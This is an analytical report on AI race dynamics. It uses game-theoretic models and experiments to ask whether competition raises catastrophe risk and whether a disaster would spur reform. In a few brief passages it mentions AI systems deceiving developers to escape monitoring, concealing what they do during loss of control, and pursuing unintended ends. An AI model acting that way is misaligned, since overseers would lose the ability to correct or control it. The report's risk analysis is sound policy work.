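# Whether competition will cause an AI disaster, and whether a disaster would make the industry safer

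## The two claims and the terms they need

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, investors and technical leads. People who worry about this competition often make two claims together. The first is that competition makes a serious AI accident more likely, because each company has a reason to hurry. The second is that one such accident would make the whole industry more careful, as crashes did in aviation.

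Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, came close to making both claims in an interview with *The Guardian* in February 2026. Landymore relays his remarks in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. Wooldridge called AI a very promising technology that hasn't been tested as rigorously as one would like, and he called the commercial pressure behind it "unbearable". He saw a real risk of a disaster like the loss of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. His examples were a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI-driven decision that brings down a major company.

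The public lecture he gave that month was milder. The abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) focuses on how inconsistent and suggestible current systems are, and does not mention a disaster. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI, but ended by calling safe deployment one of the most important technological challenges of our time.

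The airship comparison fits the first claim better than the second. Airships did not become safer after the 1937 fire. By Wooldridge's account, people lost interest in them, though the fire was not the only cause. Others expect an AI disaster to lead to reform. The technology researcher Mario Herger, interviewed in *It's going to take a catastrophic event* (Cuthbertson, 2025), thinks nobody will take the danger seriously until there is an "AI Pearl Harbor". The second claim usually means that a disaster would lead people to build AI more carefully, but it could also lead them to blame someone else and build faster.

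Both claims are about the hazard, meaning the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred:

$$h(t) = P(\text{catastrophe in year } t \mid \text{none before year } t)$$

Let $h$ be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year. Even if $h$ stays at 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%. The first claim is that racing raises $h$. The second is that $h$ drops after one large failure and stays down. The claims need separate evidence, because racing could cause an accident from which nobody learns anything, and an industry could reform after an accident unrelated to racing.

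### Who is competing, and for what

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Engineers choose the data and the training method but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, which is one reason it is hard to predict or repair. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, that let it carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which does harm through people who follow its bad advice, an agent can do harm directly.

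In this report, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are some months behind. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) has a stricter definition, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetical operations to train, including later adjustments. This report uses the looser definition because a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. The California law requires a state department to reconsider its definitions every year from 2027.

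Almost all companies compete, but most are not in a race. A carmaker that spends an extra month on brakes loses roughly a month's sales of the new model, and may win some back from buyers who value good brakes. In a race, arriving first brings a large extra reward, so each developer loses by going slower than its rivals. For AI, the prize people usually have in mind is a system that can improve itself, since whoever had it first might keep extending their lead. Jacob Coxon, who quit his research job at Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. Barber (2026) reports in *The AI Race Has No Brake* that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a self-improving superintelligence.

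OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a similar pressure. According to Cuthbertson, Altman defends the company's pace by saying that market forces compel it and that OpenAI risks falling behind if it does not launch new models. The critic and the chief executive agree that this pressure exists, but neither statement is a measurement, and an executive who wants to release a product benefits from arguing that rivals left the company no choice.

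### Safety effort and the first claim

Safety effort is the time, computing power and money that a developer spends on making a system safe rather than on making it more capable or releasing it sooner. Much of it is testing, in which staff and outside evaluators try to provoke dangerous behaviour before the public can, which is called red teaming. Developers also guard the model's weights against theft, add safeguards that block dangerous requests, and monitor what models do in use, including inside the company. They can also delay a release until the rest of this work is done, which sets them back more than any other step if a rival is about to launch.

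SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a description of how they handle most of these things, such as outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. It does not require a minimum amount of testing or a waiting period. Companies still largely decide for themselves how much effort to put into safety, so competition can influence that decision.

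The first claim then runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers are in a race, and not merely in competition.
2. Safety effort slows a developer down or uses resources that would have made its models more capable.
3. Developers therefore make less safety effort than they would without close rivals.
4. Less safety effort means a higher chance of a serious accident.
5. Laws, lawsuits, insurers and customers do not make up the difference.

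Premise 2 is not true of all safety effort. Reliable models sell better than erratic ones, so a company will make some of this effort for profit. For the argument to work, the premise has to hold only for the effort that customers do not reward. Premise 4 assumes that safety effort works. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of system safe, more of the usual testing may change little, and racing would do harm by getting the system built sooner.

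The conclusion is also weaker than the phrase "competition will cause a disaster" suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. That seems the right way to read the claim. A faulty system does the damage, and competition makes a company more likely to release it before fixing the fault. Showing this directly would require comparing the AI industry with an identical one that had no race, which is why much of the argument relies on models, experiments and evidence from other industries.

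### Accidents, misuse and slow harm

An accident is serious harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. It would be an accident if an agent wiped a hospital's records while tidying a server, but misuse if a criminal told it to wipe them. Harm that a person intended is still misuse when the AI does nearly all the work, as in the hacking operation that Anthropic partly disrupted in 2025. Herger originally described his "AI Pearl Harbor" as an attack, so it would not count as an accident either. Harm from misalignment, which means that a system pursues ends its makers did not want, does count as an accident, even though the system's behaviour may look deliberate.

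Regulators tend to draw the line elsewhere. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including through intentional misuse. That definition suits an agency that wants to count injuries, but it suits the present question less well, because careless developers and determined criminals call for different remedies and the public blames different people in each case. Carelessness and misuse do overlap when a company releases a model with weak safeguards, which makes misuse easier. If racing leads to weak safeguards, it therefore adds to the harm from misuse as well as from accidents.

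Some harm from AI builds up gradually. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how disinformation, concentrated wealth and power, and other harms could worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Wooldridge's main worry also seems to be gradual harm. Landymore describes it as the effect of flattering, human-like chatbots on vulnerable users, and cites OpenAI's admission that more than half a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of psychosis. Such harm may be worse in total than any one accident, but it lacks the single event that the second claim depends on to make the public demand change.

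### Large failures, near misses and failures nobody survives

A large failure is a single identifiable AI accident that is serious enough to hold national attention but leaves society able to respond. Official thresholds differ slightly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as an event that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Neither definition includes attention, which does not closely match the harm an accident causes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped technology policy, includes the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and rates its harm as too small to measure.

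A near miss is an event that could have become a large failure but did little harm. (The OECD paper classes near misses as "AI hazards", using "hazard" for an event or circumstance, whereas the formula above uses it for a rate.) An industry can learn from near misses with little harm done, provided that somebody outside the company hears of them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that under both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, developers mostly have to report an incident only after it has caused harm. SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or bodily injury. The main exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater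 risk of catastrophe.

The other extreme is the unsurvivable failure, after which people can no longer correct the mistake. Extinction is the clearest case, but permanent loss of control over AI systems would also qualify. Even a risk that Grey and Segerie call "catastrophic", which affects about a tenth of the world's population, leaves room for recovery. With what they call existential risks, learning from failure is impossible by definition. It may be hard to tell when a failure has become unsurvivable. In the *Q&A* (2026) from IST, a think tank on security and technology, researchers propose five levels of severity for loss of control. People could still reverse the situation at level 3 but not at level 4, when the system may already be concealing what it does.

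### The second claim

Arguments for the second claim usually start from how governments work. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes governments as often reactive by design, so that requests to regulate an abstract future danger fail. After an incident, governments are asked to respond to a failure that everyone has seen. Getting from that request to a safer industry takes several more steps.

1. A large failure happens before any unsurvivable one, and early enough for a response to matter.
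2. The public and officials see it as one event and blame AI for it.
3. Investigators can work out what went wrong, at least well enough to know what to change.
4. People react by demanding restraint, and not by demanding more AI for their own protection.
5. Somebody has a workable remedy ready, and governments adopt it as a common rule: a limit that binds every competitor at once, so that none gains by breaking ranks.
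6. The rule outlasts the public's attention, and it reduces the dangers still to come as well as the chance of a repeat.

Several of these premises adapt the criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours an immediate halt to frontier development. The essay considers whether an event is likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected, whether people attribute it to AI, whether it turns them against further AI development, and whether a policy response is available. Its standard for success is stricter than the one used here, because a rule that halved the accident rate would not meet it if companies carried on towards superintelligence. The essay also says that it is not critical for AI to have caused the event, as long as people think it did. That may be enough for the politics in premise 2, but it cannot be enough for premise 3, because engineers who misidentify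 the cause will fix the wrong thing.

AI may differ most from older technologies on premise 3. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book that argues against building superintelligence, contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. The supplement argues that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, but never finds a specific cause like the worn wire. A reader commenting on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay against counting on disasters, argues instead that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers real failures to study,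 as air crashes do. If the reader is right, a large failure could make AI safer even where it changed no laws.

There is a formal objection to premise 5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a game and predicts that a limited disaster will slow the players only if it changes what they stand to gain or lose by going first, not if it merely frightens them.

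If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, all six would be true only about 53% of the time. This figure shows how small doubts add up, but it is not an estimate. The premises are not independent, since a failure shocking enough to satisfy premise 2 would probably make premise 4 more likely, and partial reform could still happen if one or two premises were false.

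People also tend to confuse "a disaster would be enough" with "only a disaster would be enough". *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues against the latter. It says that politicians could safely wait for a disaster with earlier technologies because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. It adds that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. The essay may well be right, but that would not refute the second claim, which is only that a disaster would make the industry safer.

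### Warning shots, warning signs and fire alarms

The usual name for a disaster that makes people take a risk more seriously is a "warning shot", but writers on AI use the term in incompatible ways. *Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines it most narrowly, as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, takes nearly the opposite view, that nothing bad happens in a warning shot and that people would call it a disaster if something did. The IST researchers use the term for signals that officials could monitor and that may first appear in laboratory tests.

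Two related terms cause further confusion. The EA Forum entry defines a warning sign as any event that increases concern about an existential risk, which could include the publication of a persuasive book. "Fire alarm" comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who drew on a 1968 experiment about how people in groups react to smoke. People who see smoke may sit still for fear of looking foolish, whereas an alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds that a fire alarm signals that AI has become highly capable, typically without damage or misbehaviour.

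In this report, a warning shot is an event, harmful or not, that makes a greater future danger vivid to people who could act on it. A near miss can be one, and *Warning shots* applies the term to the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An event can be a warning shot even if nobody acts on it. The narrow version of the term requires that the event reduce risk, which would make the second claim true by definition.

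Gwern also complains that the term is circular, since people say they will believe in a risk when an event convinces them of it. The broad definition is still partly circular, because "vivid" also describes an effect on an audience, and observers can disagree about whether an event was a warning shot or a minor bug. A large failure is easier to recognise than a warning shot, from its harm and the attention it gets. But a large failure need not be a warning shot, since the public could watch one for weeks, blame it on one careless hospital or one bad software update, and see no greater danger behind it.

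## Why a race can make every developer less careful

It isn't obvious that having close rivals would make developers put less effort into safety, because an AI disaster would hurt the company that caused it, and its owners and staff have as much to lose as anyone. Economists and others have therefore built models in which each developer chooses how careful or how fast to be. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. These models can show which assumptions would lead sensible people into risks that none of them wants, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

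### How a rival limits the leader's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest version of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster that ruins everyone with probability $1 - s$.

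A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ (for "enmity") measures how much it dislikes losing. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can still win by going just below $s - D$, and its AI would then work with a probability of about $s - D$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1 - e)$. It holds back only when

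$$s(1 - e) \ge s - D, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore set its safety level at $D/e$, up to a maximum of 1. If it is any more careful, the second team has a reason to overtake it.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and $e = 1$, it can maintain 30% safety without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and $e = 0.5$, it can maintain 60% safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the developers are tied, neither can maintain any safety without falling behind.

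The teams could reach this point by small steps. Suppose $e = 1$ and the leader starts at 80% safety. The second team can win by dropping just below 50%, so the leader lowers its safety slightly to regain the lead, and the second team lowers its safety again. They stop when the second team has no precautions left to drop and the leader is at 30%. A leader that refused to go below 80% would lose to a team at just under 50%. The world would be safer than if the leader won at 30%, but the leader would gain nothing, so it has no reason to refuse.

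### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The model spreads capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more and that cutting precautions gains less. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

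| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing has only an average chance of winning and can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, while a team that sees a rival just behind it knows exactly what it has to cut. More teams increase the risk in this table because they narrow the average gap between first and second. The gap is $\mu/(n+1)$ for $n$ teams, so it halves when the field grows from two teams to five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then gamble with safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

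The finding about information depends on the rule that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces this rule with odds of winning that improve as the lead grows. Under those odds, public knowledge of every team's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost decides the race. When a small lead matters less, public knowledge is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. The paper also lets the losing team's system cause harm, which the 2013 model rules out, and the more harm it can cause, the more dangerous the race becomes. Teams that are behind cut more corners, and each team relies on the other's caution.

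### The shared hazard and the contest for the prize

The 2013 model doesn't include time, so it can't show how much a slower race would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that runs from the first AI able to automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers go through this period at the same time, and each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

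The hazard comes partly from having a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. If any one developer has a catastrophe, all three lose everything they have at stake.

A developer that goes slower reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there, exposed to the danger. Gan uses the term "value of a month", $V$, for the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period.

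Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so none falls behind. The only downside of another month's delay is that the money arrives later, at a discount rate $r$ of 0.25% a month. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as $V$ is above 0.25%.

The calculation changes for one of $N$ developers that slows down alone. It removes only $V/N$ of the hazard, because its rivals' systems are as dangerous as before. It still pays the full cost of waiting, $r$. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, which costs it $\kappa\pi(N-1)/N$ a month, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. It accepts the delay only if $V/N$ is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by $N$ gives

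$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With three developers, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A developer acting alone therefore rejects any delay that saves less than that, while an industry under a common rule would accept one that saved 0.25%.

In the baseline, racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 6%. That rule nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of computing power, but developers still finish in under six years because the supply of computing power doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

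Gan then estimates how much of the difference comes from the contest and how much from the shared hazard. The answer depends on which problem is removed first. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that moving faster did not help a developer win it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If each developer first had to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the chance would fall to 33% with the contest still running, and the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. Each problem makes the other worse, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times the weight to every private reason to hurry.

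A limit on research lowers the risk of catastrophe much less when only one developer follows it. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the reduction when the limit binds all three. Without enforcement, a promise by all three to keep to the limit wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

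One way to get the slower pace without a limit would be for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up everyone's systems, so each would take the whole hazard into account. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

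### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offers the 18 months and the 75% as judgments. Gan assumed the 50% research share, the 5% safety share, the growth of computing power and the size of the prize, and chose $\kappa$ so that racing developers would pick 50%. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgments, that outside risk assessments and government caps would together reduce the 75% to about 40%. The 69 months and the 6% are results, but they depend on all of these choices.

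Gan's assumption that developers race at 50% also nearly guarantees the contest's large share of the 8.3%. Under that assumption, impatience and the shared hazard can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the rest must come from the contest.

Changing one input at a time moves the chance of catastrophe as follows:

| Change to the baseline | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
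| Chance of catastrophe at full speed set to 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Takeoff period of 36 months at full speed | 75% | 4% |
| Two developers | 53% | 6% |
| Four or five developers | 81% | 6% |
| A lead improves the odds half as much | 49% | 6% |
| A quarter of computing power goes to safety | 54% | 4% |

Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in every row, but the size of the gap varies a lot. When the hazard is set to 25%, the contest accounts for less than half of that hazard on average. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ makes 50% an equilibrium, and the baseline no longer holds.

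The last row shows that when safety gets more computing power, each stage becomes less dangerous, but developers respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. Audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, would have the same effect.

The most important assumption is probably that safety research works. If it produced no knowledge, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure, $V$ would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The 6% is therefore less credible if another year of safety research is unlikely to teach us much.

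### Can a shared danger hold the racers back?

One might expect developers to slow down if the danger were great enough. In some models they do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to increase their capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed $g < 1$. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, $\beta$, with its rival's.

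A firm that races gains $1 - g$ more capability per unit of time than one that keeps to the threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by only $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. A firm whose rival always races gives up the full $(1 - g)\alpha$ of profit growth by holding back. These two amounts are the cutoffs for the hazard. Steady restraint can't last if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium above the upper one, since even a leader whose rival always races does better by keeping to the threshold for a while. Between the cutoffs, either steady restraint or racing everywhere can sustain itself.

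With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping to the threshold, but each will race if it expects the other to. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and firms are more patient, but it also requires the firms to start near the threshold. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

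Secrecy makes restraint harder here. If a firm's new capability becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, some time after building it, the firm could race in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone responded. In part of the middle range, firms therefore stay restrained only if the delay is short. In *Racing to the Precipice*, secrecy generally makes things safer, because teams choose only once and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety. Here the firms choose repeatedly, and they can match each other's restraint only if they can see it.

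*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends this to a model where stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

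*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a greater shared danger doesn't deter a race at all. To illustrate with invented numbers, say that deploying first is worth 10, coming second is worth 0, and the expected loss from ruin is 50 for each developer, whoever deploys. The first to deploy gets −40 and the other gets −50, so it is better to be first. If the expected loss from ruin rises to 500, the payoffs are −490 and −500, and being first is still better by 10, because both developers bear the same loss from ruin. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite an expected net loss the "suicide region", which grows as ruin gets worse.

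In the example, both players would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0. Tan's result excludes that outcome because it assumes that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that holds back may lead its rival to hold back too, which reduces the danger. Tan makes a similar distinction when discussing Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. They modelled developers deciding whether to start a race, while Tan modelled developers already in one.

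So the disagreement is mostly about whether one developer's caution changes what the others do. AI companies see each other's products but not the models they are still testing, so Fudenberg and Koh's version with delayed news fits best. In that version, restraint is possible, but it is fragile unless the hazard is very high.

### Are more competitors always worse?

In Gan's baseline, as the number of developers grows, each one takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The monthly saving each demands before slowing down rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The baseline assumes that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If every new developer brings its own hazard, each may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

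Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry makes it more dangerous. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread across more firms, more of it goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a losing bet on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

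Their critical number of firms also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

In an earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different answer. In that model, a single developer is safest, two competitors are typically the most dangerous, and further competitors reduce the recklessness. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer, so a new competitor adds danger only if it is more reckless than the rest. Its presence also makes a small cut in precautions less likely to decide who wins, so developers have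 less reason to make one. Under Polborn's formula, this holds when even the most reckless player cares less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe. If winning matters more than avoiding catastrophe, a third competitor increases the danger.

The other models seem closer to the truth for AI on this point, because each extra developer trains and runs its own systems, any of which could fail. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) adds that the number of competitors isn't fixed in advance, because only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race where everyone has to invest.

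The models also differ on what one careful developer can achieve. In Polborn's model it achieves nothing, because the least careful developer determines the danger for everyone, so all the developers end up equally careless, however much some of them fear a catastrophe. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way. The more hopeful result requires a commitment that rivals believe, but a company can usually revise its own safety policy whenever it likes.

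### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

All of these models assume that caution makes a developer slower or weaker. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, subtracts safety from capability, and Gan assumes that safety research and capability research need the same chips. Some safety work doesn't slow or weaken a developer, and Gan partly allows for this by assuming that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own. If cutting corners gained a developer very little, most of the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* would disappear. With two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the danger disappears completely once $\mu$ is at least twice $e$.

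The assumption of a single winner is also stronger in some models than in others. In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead decides the race, and in Tan's the loser gets roughly nothing. A lead matters much less in Gan's contest, where a developer a full year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, against 33% if all three are level. This still produces the 75% baseline, but only because Gan fitted the contest to do so. A lead might matter even less in an ordinary software market, where customers can switch to next year's better model. A race for an AI that improves itself would be much closer to Tan's version. Nobody knows which of these the companies are in, and their behaviour depends more on which one they think they are in.

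Several leaders of AI developers say that the hazard is real. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange from January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Their answers fit the middle range of the paper's first model, where each firm would rather slow down, but only if the others do too.

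Statements like these are easy to make, and they don't show how large a risk the speakers have in mind. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, far below the 75% baseline. A developer that believes the low figure may see too little risk for restraint to last. If Polborn is right that the least worried developer sets the pace, agreement among three chief executives won't help much when a fourth thinks the danger is imaginary.

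Liability could change the result. Only the developer that deployed the system would have to pay, so the cost would no longer cancel out. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calculates that the suicide region closes when the liability reaches twice one player's cost of ruin, which is the combined cost to both players in a two-player race. Sharing the prize would also close it, by making second place worth something. Nobody could collect damages after an unsurvivable disaster, but Tan replies that a developer can't tell beforehand whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or an unsurvivable one, so the threat of being sued over a survivable one discourages both. That seems right, but a company can't lose more than it owns, and either kind of disaster could cost far more than that.

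The risk of getting caught may not deter a developer from skipping precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers that meet in pairs and either follow precautions or skip them. Those that skip them move faster, but may be caught and lose that round's sales. In a short race, getting caught makes almost no difference because the final prize is worth so much more than the sales along the way. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the practice spreads whenever its chance of ending in disaster is below about 78%, even though all the developers would do better if everyone followed precautions once that chance is above about 33%.

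In a long race, sales matter more than the distant prize. Under the paper's example payoffs, a 50% chance in each round that unsafe conduct will be exposed is then enough to make caution the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, even if a disaster were impossible. Cimpeanu and colleagues even find cases in which developers are more cautious than is good for them as a group. Exposing unsafe conduct should therefore influence a company that depends on this year's customers more than one that expects to win everything within a few years.

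## Whether AI developers have cut safety work under competition

The formal models assume that developers skip precautions whenever that helps them win. But people don't always act in their own interest, and a company isn't a single decision-maker, so the assumption needs checking against how people and companies behave. The evidence comes from experiments with volunteers, companies' own policies, and staff and testers who have talked to journalists.

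### An AI race played by volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers played rival companies in an online race. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more per round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

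At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of their choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. The screen displayed each player's current risk in every round.

The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules, and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

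| Maximum risk | People analysed | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two reckless players could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two careful players. Unsafe could tempt them because a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win all 100 units against a rival who always chose Safe, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

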